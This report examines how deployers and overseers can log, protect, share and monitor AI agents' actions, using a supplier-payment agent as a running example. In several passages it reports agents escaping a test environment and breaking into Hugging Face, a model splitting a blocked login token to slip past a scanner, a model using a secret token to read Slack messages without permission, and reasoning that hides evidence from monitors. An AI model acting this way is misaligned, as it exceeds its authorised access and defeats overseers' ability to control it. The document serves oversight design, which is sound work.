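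The recorder publishes its digests on a blockchain so that two companies in a dispute can check a record without having agreed on a referee beforehand. The paper acknowledges that a public log or a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already have an agreed auditor. An independent overseer would be such an auditor, so a system built around one wouldn't need a blockchain. Schneier and Kelsey suggest another inexpensive option, in which machines record each other's latest digests in their own logs. If the manufacturer and its payments platform did this, neither could rewrite its history without contradicting the other's log.

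In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) assumes that neither the agent nor whoever runs it can be trusted to keep the record. In his protocol, Sello, the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. The manufacturer's payments platform would sign a receipt for each payment order, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. An agent that falsified its own log could not forge the matching receipt, because it would not have the platform's signing key.

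| Design | Protects the record from | Measured cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | The hosting company and other agents on the machine | Each turn takes 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation | Physical attacks, and leaks through side effects such as timing |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Anyone who controls the machine after the digest has left | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging | Actions that bypass the recorder |
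| Sello | The agent and its operator | 0.45 milliseconds of computing per receipt | Services that issue no receipts or collude with the operator |

These measurements aren't directly comparable. Omega's figures cover the whole protected environment, including slower model inference. The Agent Flight Recorder ran mostly on simulated work, with only 38 events from real coding tasks, and about one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the system was preparing a digest for publication. Figuera measured Sello on a laptop with a stand-in for the public log, so his figure excludes network delays. Even so, in every case logging takes very little time compared with a model call that lasts seconds, so performance is not a good reason to leave an agent's log unprotected.

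Sello is harder to adopt than Omega or the Agent Flight Recorder. Those two need only the cooperation of whoever runs the agent, but Sello needs every service the agent uses to issue receipts, and Figuera says that none has a reason to. He suggests that a legal requirement might change this, or that payment systems could settle only transactions that come with a receipt. Payments seem the most promising place to start, since banks and platforms already keep detailed records and argue with customers about who authorised what.

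Sello also leaves the agent's owner in charge of disclosure. An owner under investigation can't alter the receipts, but only the owner can decrypt them. Figuera sketches an extension, not yet built, that would also encrypt each receipt to a regulator's key so that the regulator could read it without the owner's help.

### What only a witness can supply

None of these designs proves that an entry was true. If the manufacturer's agent logs that it confirmed the new account by phone, Omega will store the claim in encrypted memory and the Agent Flight Recorder will publish a digest that depends on it. Both would protect the claim from later edits, but neither checks whether the call took place, which the phone company's records would show.

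Investigators can also check much of an agent's work against records that others made independently. The ledger's access log can show whether the agent looked up the old account, and an investigator can compare the deployer's log with the bank's and the developer's records. A signed receipt from the service that carried out a tool call would expose a false entry about that call, unless the agent had also tampered with the service or the service was colluding.

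Detecting omissions also requires a witness, because a hash chain shows that someone removed an entry but not that an action was never logged. Accountants have long dealt with this by comparing a company's books with its bank statement. Similarly, a payment that appears on the statement but not in the agent's log is an omission, and finding it takes no cryptography. The comparison works only if the witness's list is complete. Figuera warns that a log operator could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass their checks. An owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having services publish each receipt in several independent logs.

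Outside services cannot record everything an agent does. An agent that copies a file between folders on its own machine, for example, contacts no service and triggers no receipt. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls in protected hardware, so that an outsider could verify that the gateway in place was unmodified. This would help, but an agent might still find a route around the gateway. Figuera suggests that chosen services issue receipts at fixed intervals whether or not the agent calls them, so that a missing receipt would be a sign that someone was suppressing records. The operator could suppress these receipts too, and even a complete set would not show what the agent did on its own machine.

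Many of the actions that a deployer can't undo, such as sending money, emailing a customer or publishing software, involve another organisation's systems, and that organisation could act as a witness. An overseer could ask for signed receipts for these actions, which include many of the most dangerous ones, before trying to cover everything an agent does.

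## The privacy and security costs of sending records out

Signed receipts reveal little, but an investigator also needs the email, the purchase order and the agent's reasoning, which contain information about people who never dealt with the agent. Every organisation that receives a copy of these records can leak it or use it for something the manufacturer never intended.

The trace of one payment can expose at least five kinds of information.

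| What the record contains | In the supplier payment | Who suffers if it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages | The finance officer's instructions, including a remark about a cash shortage | The officer and the manufacturer |
| Other people's data | Names, phone numbers and bank details in the supplier's email | People who may not know the agent exists |
| Passwords and keys | The agent's login for the payments platform | Anyone whose money or data the login can reach |
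| Trade secrets | Prices, discounts and order volumes | The manufacturer and its supplier |
| Employees' conduct | How long the officer looked at an invoice before approving it | The officer, who may face discipline |

Passwords and keys are the easiest of these to deal with, because a deployer can remove them before writing the record without losing evidence. An investigator needs to know which login the agent used and what access it gave, but never the password or key itself. In 2018 Twitter advised all of its roughly 330 million users to consider changing their passwords, because a bug had written passwords unprotected into an internal log.

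Records of employees' conduct are harder to handle, because a manager could misuse the same entries an overseer needs. The time an officer spent on an approval helps show whether the approval was meaningful, but it also lets a manager rank staff by speed. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, cite earlier work showing that record-keeping for accountability can create surveillance concerns and generate resistance. An officer who distrusts the log may settle doubtful invoices by phone, leaving the record less complete.

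### Complete logs under European data protection law

Two principles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) make complete logs harder to justify. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes. Breaching either principle can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

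A complete log is valuable because nobody knows beforehand which detail will explain a failure. For example, hidden text in an email can look irrelevant until it turns out to have made an agent redirect a payment. But data minimisation is supposed to rule out collecting or keeping data just because it might be needed later.

The GDPR doesn't ban detailed logs, though. It also requires data to be adequate for their purpose, and a log meant for investigating misdirected payments is inadequate if it has too little detail to explain one. The manufacturer could define its purpose as detecting and investigating agent failures, then justify each field and set a date for deletion. The case for detailed logs is fairly strong for an agent that moves money and much weaker for one that summarises newsletters.

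Sending the records outside the company requires a further justification, because the manufacturer collected the supplier's details to pay invoices and oversight by an outsider is a different use. A law requiring the transfer would provide the clearest legal basis. Without such a law, the manufacturer would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests and weigh them against the interests of the people in the records.

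Replacing names with codes helps somewhat. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone from it. It can still be personal data for the sender, who holds the key. The manufacturer would therefore still have to tell people that the overseer receives their data, even if the overseer couldn't identify them.

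People can also ask the manufacturer to delete their data, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. The manufacturer can comply without breaking its hash chain if it stores the text separately and puts only a digest in the chain, computed from the text combined with a long random number. Once the manufacturer deletes the text and the number, nobody can learn anything useful from the remaining digest.

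### The ChatGPT logs

Even if a deployer sets a narrow purpose for its records, a court can order their use for another. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that it had infringed copyright by training its models on news articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the output might contain evidence.

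According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The court order suspended this for consumer accounts, the Team plan and most API customers. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or those whose contracts meant that OpenAI stored none of their data. OpenAI put the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also warned that keeping deleted chats longer would create new risks of a data breach.

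OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required it to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also had to keep preserving output for accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, wherever the requests came from.

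The conversations OpenAI handed over came from a different set. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, recounts that the publishers asked for 120 million logs but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search that sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang refused, reasoning that the other conversations could also bear on OpenAI's fair-use defence, for instance by showing whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals.

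District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found that the small sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order protected those interests sufficiently. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from the subjects of wiretaps, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications".

The sample of ChatGPT logs was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out deleted and temporary chats. The publishers' lawyers therefore received only conversations that users had left in their chat history.

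A second group of plaintiffs then sought the same 20 million logs, and OpenAI (2025) objected to an order to hand them over. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

Removing identifying details satisfied neither side. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that people can often work out who is behind "anonymized" data. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, the publishers allege that OpenAI's first delivery was so heavily redacted that the court called it unusable. Both complaints could be right, since deleting every name may make a text useless as evidence and still leave an account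 of someone's job and illness that identifies them. If OpenAI's process left identifying details in one in 1,000 of the 20 million chats, 20,000 chats would still contain them.

OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied with the order for 20 million logs, under controls meant to stop the Times copying or printing irrelevant material. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had destroyed chat histories and hidden its ability to search its data. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* in the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment in early November.

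OpenAI had kept these chats largely so that users could return to them, and they became evidence in a copyright dispute that didn't involve those users. An overseer's archive could attract similar demands. It would hold records from many deployers in one place, and the overseer might resist a demand less strongly than a company that would anger its own customers by complying. Keeping no records is the only sure protection against a court demand, but it would also leave investigators with nothing to examine.

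### Live data from cars, protected sound from cockpits

China already requires a large number of private vehicles to send live data. Under the 2016 edition of its national standard GB/T 32960, electric vehicles must report at least every 30 seconds on their speed, mileage, location, battery charge, voltages, temperatures, motor condition and fault alarms. After an alarm of the most serious grade, the vehicle also sends second-by-second data for the 30 seconds before and after the fault. The data goes to the manufacturer, which forwards it to local and national platforms.

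The Associated Press reported in November 2018 that more than 200 manufacturers were sending at least 61 data points per vehicle to government-backed centres. Officials said the data was used to improve public safety, support industrial development, plan infrastructure and prevent subsidy fraud. Critics said the data went beyond what those goals required, and that the government could use it for surveillance or to undercut foreign carmakers. Many owners did not know their vehicles were sending it. An official at the Shanghai centre denied that the centre existed for surveillance but said the police could get data through a formal request.

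Most of the privacy risk comes from the location field. A car driven for two hours a day sends about 240 locations at 30-second intervals, easily enough to identify the driver's home and workplace. Detecting an overheating battery requires temperatures and voltages, so a feed limited to battery safety could leave location out until an alarm goes off. Preventing subsidy fraud requires mileage, and planning charging stations requires only totals by district, but when one feed serves several purposes, almost any field can look necessary.

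Aviation law allows cockpit recorders to capture everything the pilots say but limits what others may do with the recordings. International rules bar governments from releasing them for purposes other than accident investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to current and future investigations. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board may not publish the audio, but it releases relevant parts of the transcript. The FAA does not use voice recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences.

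American litigants can obtain a cockpit recording only if a judge reviews it in private and concludes that they can't have a fair trial without it. No comparable statute protected ChatGPT users, so Judges Wang and Stein weighed the users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. If lawmakers want deployers to send detailed agent records to an overseer, a rule like the one for cockpit recordings would remove a reasonable objection to sending them.

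Agent records would depend more on such a rule for protection than cockpit recordings do. A cockpit recorder overwrites itself within hours and rarely leaves the aircraft for an investigator's laboratory, whereas an overseer with a live feed could look through a deployer's affairs every day. The law on cockpits also protects voices more than measurements, a distinction that suits agent records quite well. Emails and chains of thought resemble the voices, while times, amounts and error codes resemble the measurements.

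### Attacks on the store and the link

Legal limits don't prevent theft. In December 2024 Der Spiegel reported that Volkswagen's software subsidiary had left data from about 800,000 electric cars in cloud storage, where it could be accessed without breaking into any of the cars. The data included precise locations for about 460,000 of them.

Suppose 100 deployers each have a 1% chance per year of losing their records to a thief. On average, one deployer loses its records each year. If they all send copies to a central store that also has a 1% chance per year of a breach, the expected number of deployers affected each year doubles to two, because the originals are still at risk. A breach of the central store would also expose all 100 deployers' records at once. A well-run overseer might protect its store better than an ordinary manufacturer does, but the store would also attract more capable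 attackers.

The link used to send records out is a separate security risk. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-monitoring product from the American firm SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers then compromised about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. Monitoring software is attractive to attackers because it has access to much of a customer's network and a legitimate reason to communicate outside it.

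A one-way link, or data diode, carries records to the overseer and lets nothing back. It is usually an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the deployer's end and only a receiver at the overseer's, so someone who takes over the overseer's computers can't send commands through it. The overseer also can't confirm receipt or ask for a lost record, so the deployer has to number its records and repeat them. To stop an agent, the overseer needs a second channel. If that channel accepts only signed stop orders, an attacker who steals the signing key can interrupt the manufacturer's payments but can't make any.

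Most deployers rent cloud servers, where they can't install such hardware. They can approximate it by opening every connection from their own side and giving the overseer no login. This is weaker because it depends on the software having no flaws.

A one-way link also doesn't protect the overseer. Agent records can contain text that attackers wrote, and hidden instructions in a supplier's email, for example, might manipulate a language model that reads the log. The overseer should therefore only let that model raise alerts.

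Encryption protects the records from someone who taps the link or steals a disk, but not from someone using a stolen staff account, because the system decrypts the records for that account as usual. Using a different key for each deployer and each day limits the damage from a stolen key, which then opens only one day of one deployer's records.

Access logging adds an entry whenever someone opens a record. This makes snooping riskier, though it can't prevent it, and shows afterwards which records a thief took. The overseer's staff have a motive to edit this log, so the overseer should send digests of it to the deployers. A deployer could then check who had looked at its records.

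### What each remedy loses

**Redaction at source** means removing sensitive details before the record leaves the deployer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI estimated it would need about 12 weeks to prepare 20 million logs, so redaction for a live feed has to happen automatically as the agent writes each entry. But if a trace contains 50 identifying details and a filter has an independent 99% chance of catching each one, it will still miss at least one in about 40% of such traces.

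Redaction can also remove the cause of a failure from the record, such as instructions hidden in an email. A deployer can preserve more information about account numbers by replacing each one with a code computed from the number and a secret key. The same number always produces the same code, so the overseer can see that the account on the invoice differs from the one in the ledger without learning either number. But the overseer can't ask a bank to freeze the account until the manufacturer supplies the real number.

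**Aggregate statistics** hide individual records inside totals. Anthropic described a system that produces them, Clio, in December 2024. A model briefly describes each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups similar descriptions. A model then summarises each group, and the system discards groups that have too few users or whose summaries still reveal something private. These steps do not mathematically guarantee privacy. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

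Totals would reveal a sustained fraud against the manufacturer. Its agent makes 1,440 payments a day, of which perhaps three normally go to newly changed accounts. If a fraudster diverts one payment in 50 to such an account, the daily count rises to about 32. A single diverted payment raises it only from three to four, which looks like chance. Formal privacy methods add random noise to small counts so that outsiders can't infer one person's data, and that noise would hide the single payment.

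Staged access gives the overseer a little information at first and more when the overseer has a reason to see it. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a full trace may expose sensitive data, while a summary may leave out evidence needed to challenge a decision. They recommend separate views for developers, operators, auditors, users and affected third parties, all tied to the same action identifier. A supplier could then see what happened to its own payment without seeing anyone else's.

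Each stage takes time. If the overseer needs two hours to get approval for the second stage and the finance officer needs two more to decide, a three-hour window for cancelling the payment will have closed by then. The first stage therefore has to contain enough information to justify holding the payment.

**Sealed records** leave the deployer at once in encrypted form and are meant to stay closed until a trigger occurs. This protects them from destruction as well as from casual reading. But a deployer that holds the only key can refuse to open the records, and if the overseer holds it instead, it could open them before the trigger.

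Secret sharing splits the key among several parties. If the key is 7, it can be encoded as the point where the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis. The manufacturer gets the point (1, 10), the overseer gets (2, 13) and an arbitrator gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and recover the key, but one alone cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic that makes a single share reveal nothing about the key. The overseer and the arbitrator could open the records together without the manufacturer, but neither could do so alone.

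While records are sealed, no reader can notice a problem that the triggers weren't designed to catch. The key can also be lost. In Sello, a protocol in which outside services issue encrypted receipts, an owner who loses the key can never read past receipts, and Figuera leaves backup keys out of the first version. Each receipt also has an unencrypted header containing a fixed reference to the agent's authorisation and an identifier for the service's signing key. Anyone who knows the reference could count the agent's calls to each service, even though the content is encrypted.

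**A protected environment** lets an overseer analyze records without moving them. The overseer sends a program to a confidential virtual machine, and only the result leaves. However, the overseer has to know what to ask and can't easily investigate a surprising result by reading the surrounding records. The hardware may also leak data, and someone has to check the results because enough narrow questions can reconstruct a record.

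### A feed for the supplier payment

These methods work best together, because each suits a different part of the record. The manufacturer could divide its payment records as follows.

| When | What the overseer can read |
|---|---|
| Before each payment goes out | Time, amount, coded payee and account, whether the account matches the ledger, whether a person approved |
| Every day | Total payments, changed accounts and missing records |
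| When the accounts don't match | The real payee and account number |
| When two of the three keyholders agree | The email, the chain of thought and the tool results, which the overseer has held in sealed form since the payment |
| Never | Passwords and keys |

With the original bad invoice, this feed loses almost nothing. The codes for the two accounts differ, so the overseer can ask the manufacturer to hold the payment without reading anyone's email. Investigators can open the email the following week.

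This check misses the fraud if the fraudster has also altered the ledger, because the codes then match and the payment goes through. An overseer reading the full email might have noticed a strange sender's address or an unusually urgent tone. The manufacturer could regain some of the chance of catching such clues by running the overseer's monitor inside a protected environment that sends out only a warning and the payment's identifier. If the monitor also misses the fraud, the real supplier's complaint becomes the prompt to examine the sealed records, so the overseer must keep them until suppliers have had time to complain.

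## Turning a live feed into an intervention

A faster feed shortens only one part of the delay between an agent's action and its shutdown. The rest depends on when a monitor reads the record, how much evidence it waits for, and how many other alerts the reviewer has to answer.

### Before, during or after

A monitor can read an agent's record before an action takes effect, while the job is still running, or after the job has ended. In an optional mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews each tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs, and blocks risky calls or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI tested this reviewer on runs from the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions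 in each run.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter check. When a classifier detects a model trying to escape its test environment, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

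Checking one action at a time can miss a problem that is spread over several. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a scanner blocked a model from using a login token. The model split the token into two fragments and reassembled them when its program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole job and can pause it and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

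Google DeepMind's prototype monitor for coding agents works after the fact, as Shah and Flynn explain in *Securing the future of AI agents* (2026).

The table uses the payment agent to estimate roughly how much each timing costs and how much delay it adds. It keeps the earlier assumptions of 20 tool calls per payment, a text that grows from 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, and a monitor that costs $1 per million tokens. It also assumes that each check takes two seconds and that the payment is the last call.

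| When the monitor reads | Wait added per payment | Reading cost per 100,000 payments | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every tool call | 40 seconds | $58,000 | Any harmful call that it recognises |
| Before the payment call only | 2 seconds | $4,800 | The bad payment, but not an earlier leak of data |
| During the run, after every five calls | None | $14,000 | Later calls in the same job |
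| After the run | None | $5,000 | Repeats of the fault, and this payment if the bank can still cancel it |

Checking every call costs almost twelve times as much as reading the finished trace once, because the monitor has to reread the whole trace so far each time. Model providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which would reduce the difference. The delay may matter more than the cost, because the agent takes about a minute per payment and 40 seconds of checks would make each one take two-thirds longer.

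Few deployers will want to accept this for every action. Shah and Flynn recommend delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions and blocking for particularly dangerous ones. Partnership on AI considers stakes, reversibility and how much freedom the agent's design allows, for instance to choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions. It also recommends combining checks before, during and across steps, since each catches different failures. For the manufacturer, checking each payment beforehand and reviewing the finished trace would cost about $9,800 per 100,000 payments and add two seconds to each payment.

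There is still little evidence on how well review during a run works. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems too lenient for one of the misses, a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine if it had not timed out. The replay also used failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence about new ones.

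### Waiting for enough evidence

A monitor that follows a whole job has to decide when several slightly odd steps amount to a problem. Raising the alarm too readily interrupts legitimate work, but waiting lets a misbehaving agent carry on. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. E. S. Page proposed a standard method in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) to help inspectors notice when a factory process had started to go wrong.

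Page's method keeps a running total. An observation raises the total if it is more typical of trouble than of normal operation, and otherwise lowers it. The total never falls below zero, so a long spell of good behaviour can't hide a new fault. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold:

> Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ))), with an alarm once Sₙ ≥ h

Here Sₙ is the total after observation xₙ, and h is the threshold. The terms f₀ and f₁ give the probability of that observation in normal operation and in trouble, and ln is the natural logarithm.

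A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. Gary Lorden worked out the terms of this trade in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971). He proved that when false alarms are rare, no method can do appreciably better than

> detection delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, and I is the average amount that each observation adds to the total once trouble has begun. The delay is an average for the least favourable history before the change. Page's method comes close to this limit if the threshold is about ln(γ).

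Suppose hidden instructions in an email take over the payment agent and make its tool calls slightly unusual. A monitor scores each call for oddness. Normal calls average zero, with a standard deviation of one, and calls after the takeover average one. If the scores follow a bell curve, each call adds its score minus 0.5 to the running total, and I = 0.5.

The agent makes 1,200 tool calls an hour. If the manufacturer tolerates one false alarm a week, γ is 201,600 and its logarithm is about 12.2. The monitor then needs about 24 calls, or 73 seconds, to detect the takeover. With one false alarm an hour, it would still need 14 calls, or 43 seconds, so waiting half a minute longer avoids more than 99% of the false alarms.

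Weak evidence delays detection much more. If the takeover raises the average score by only a quarter, I falls to 1/32 and the delay rises to about 390 calls, or 20 minutes. A deployer that wants faster detection will therefore usually gain more from giving its monitor better evidence than from accepting more false alarms.

The formula is less reassuring if the agent can do all the damage in one call. If the first odd call is the payment itself, 73 seconds is too long and only a check before the call will help. Lorden's result also assumes that observations are independent and that the pattern of misbehavior is known in advance. An agent's steps depend on one another, so a single strange but harmless email could make the next 20 calls look odd and produce more false alarms than the formula predicts.

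### A million actions a day

One false alarm a week from one agent is easy to live with, but a company that runs many agents will get far more.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. Every day the reviewers receive nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. In general,

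> share of alerts that are real = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, r is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions that it flags. At ten minutes each, the day's alerts would take 168 hours to review, which is a full shift for 21 people. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one harmless action in 100,000, there would be about ten false alerts beside the nine real ones, and one person could review them all in just over three hours.

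OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's most capable widely released model, reports how often a real monitor raised flags. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, had Astra redo the final turn of each with simulated tools, and ran its monitor on the results. The monitor flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) as severe, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not have expected the behaviour and would strongly object to it. It gave lesser flags to 13.62% of tasks.

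These rates are per task. If each task involved 20 actions, a million actions would amount to 50,000 tasks, with about 31 severe flags and 6,800 lesser ones. One reviewer could handle the severe flags in a little over five hours. Reviewing the lesser flags would take about 142 people, so a company would have to summarise or sample them.

Some of the severe flags raised real concerns. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The conversation contained no explicit permission to extract the token. A reviewer would have to find out what the user was entitled to authorise, which could easily take more than ten minutes.

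OpenAI reserves the highest severity level for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, every alert at that level has been either a false positive or an artificial test of the monitor. This is roughly what we should expect when the event is so rare that it may not have happened yet, but it makes the people who answer these alerts likely to expect another false alarm.

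The number of alerts also depends on the agent. On the same tasks, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, triggered 73 severe flags, more than twice as many as Astra. A better-behaved agent therefore gives reviewers less work even with the same monitor, but it also makes each remaining alert easier to dismiss.

Computer security teams have had this problem for years. Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They also cite, second-hand, a figure that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, though night shifts and staff shortages could explain some of it.

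Anthropic has described a similar problem among its own reviewers. Its automated monitors check its training environments for tasks that reward cheating. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The reviewers were checking training tasks rather than live agents, and Anthropic doesn't blame fatigue, but the case shows that a person can receive a correct alert and still not act on it.

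### What the monitors achieve and what they cost

Shah and Flynn write that Google DeepMind judges its monitoring by coverage, recall and time-to-response. Coverage is the share of agents' activity that the monitors read, and recall is the share of misbehaviour in that activity that they catch. The measures are most informative together. If monitors cover 90% of activity and catch 80% of the misbehaviour in it, and staff respond in time to half of those alerts, the company stops only 36% of the misbehaviour. The post gives no values for these measures, so outsiders can't calculate Google DeepMind's figure.

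They report that most of the events flagged in a review of a million coding tasks came from agents that had misunderstood a request or were too eager to complete it, not from hostile intent. The manufacturer would lose the same $1,000 either way, but the cause affects what the reviewer does next. Clearer instructions may prevent a misunderstanding, while an agent with hostile aims calls for a shutdown and a search through its earlier work. The review also helped Google build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, so that staff can respond to problems such as accidental data deletion as they happen.

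OpenAI tests monitors on tasks with known answers. Its main score combines the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches with the share of harmless cases that it correctly clears. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 90% and clears 99% scores 89%, but it would raise 10,000 false alerts on a million harmless actions. Such scores help in comparing monitors, but a deployer also needs to know each monitor's false-alarm rate on ordinary work, to several decimal places.

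The cost of monitoring varies widely. Partnership on AI warns that it can be comparable to the already high cost of running the agents. It may also be far lower, since Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers from 23% to about 1% by using two stages. If the fuller second stage still adds 23% overhead to the traffic it checks, it can check at most about 4% of all traffic while keeping the total at 1%. The lighter first stage then limits the accuracy of the whole system, because the second stage never checks what the first lets through.

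Those classifiers look for forbidden content in a model's output. A monitor that follows a long job and compares it with the user's instructions must process more text, and probably can't run on as little compute. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this comes "with significant compute cost".

### When the reasoning is harder to read

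OpenAI's production monitor for Astra reads the inputs, chain of thought, tool calls and tool results. In the company's tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those limited to actions and final answers. OpenAI considers highly destructive actions obvious enough to flag without the chain of thought. The reasoning helps more in ambiguous cases, such as when research came out badly and the cause could be either incompetence or intent.

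This source of evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information in its chain of thought. The decline appeared even in tests that didn't encourage the model to hide anything. Most of it came from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needs, though Astra's chain of thought was also more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but not in every test. On some health questions, a change OpenAI had introduced shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning appeared to justify them independently.

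Astra's actions alone were somewhat easier to interpret than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but monitors with access to everything still generally did worse on Astra.

Astra's design is a separate concern. Fortune (2026) reported that a new process leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language, which makes it much harder for people to follow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that earlier coverage in The Information had caused undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the technique. If the reasoning is merely short, OpenAI can train or instruct the model to write more, but a monitor that reads text cannot check reasoning that never becomes text, however long the model works.

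A less informative chain of thought lowers I in Lorden's formula. If each of the payment agent's tool calls provided half as much evidence, the monitor would need about 49 calls instead of 24 to detect the takeover at the same false-alarm rate. To keep the old delay, the deployer would have to accept many more false alarms or find other evidence.

In response to the concern, OpenAI cites its evaluations, which suggest that Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions. It also regards rapid detection and containment as a second layer of defence behind the model's good behaviour, and it is looking for other evidence, such as signals from the model's internal computations. But OpenAI acknowledges that similar declines in future models would probably soon leave it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it won't accept further decline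 past a certain limit without new ways to show that its models behave well outside training.

A deployer can already reduce its dependence on the chain of thought by using fixed rules. For example, the check that compares an invoice's account number with the ledger works the same way whatever the model writes in its reasoning. Cases that no such rule covers are harder, and the reasoning is often the best evidence available for them.

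### OpenAI's response targets

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set targets for the steps that follow detection. Its August 2026 report describes a system that connects its chain-of-thought monitors to security and research staff and aims to notify them within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

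If each step takes its full 30 minutes, the decision to pause comes an hour after the concern surfaces, not counting the time the monitor takes to notice the problem or the time staff take to shut the agent down. The manufacturer loses $1,200 an hour, so these targets would cut the loss during the finance officer's two-hour review from $2,400 to $1,200. They would still be far too slow for an agent that can do irreversible damage within minutes.

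The default may be more valuable than the deadlines. Under many procedures, an agent keeps running until someone proves that it is doing harm. OpenAI's rule stops it unless someone shows that the alarm is false. Pausing on an uncertain alert makes sense if

> p × L > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the alert is real, L is the loss that a pause would avert, and C is the cost of interrupting harmless work. If a needless pause costs $100 and a missed attack costs $50,000, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 0.2%. In the example with a million daily actions, only 0.9% of alerts were real, but that is still more than four times the threshold.

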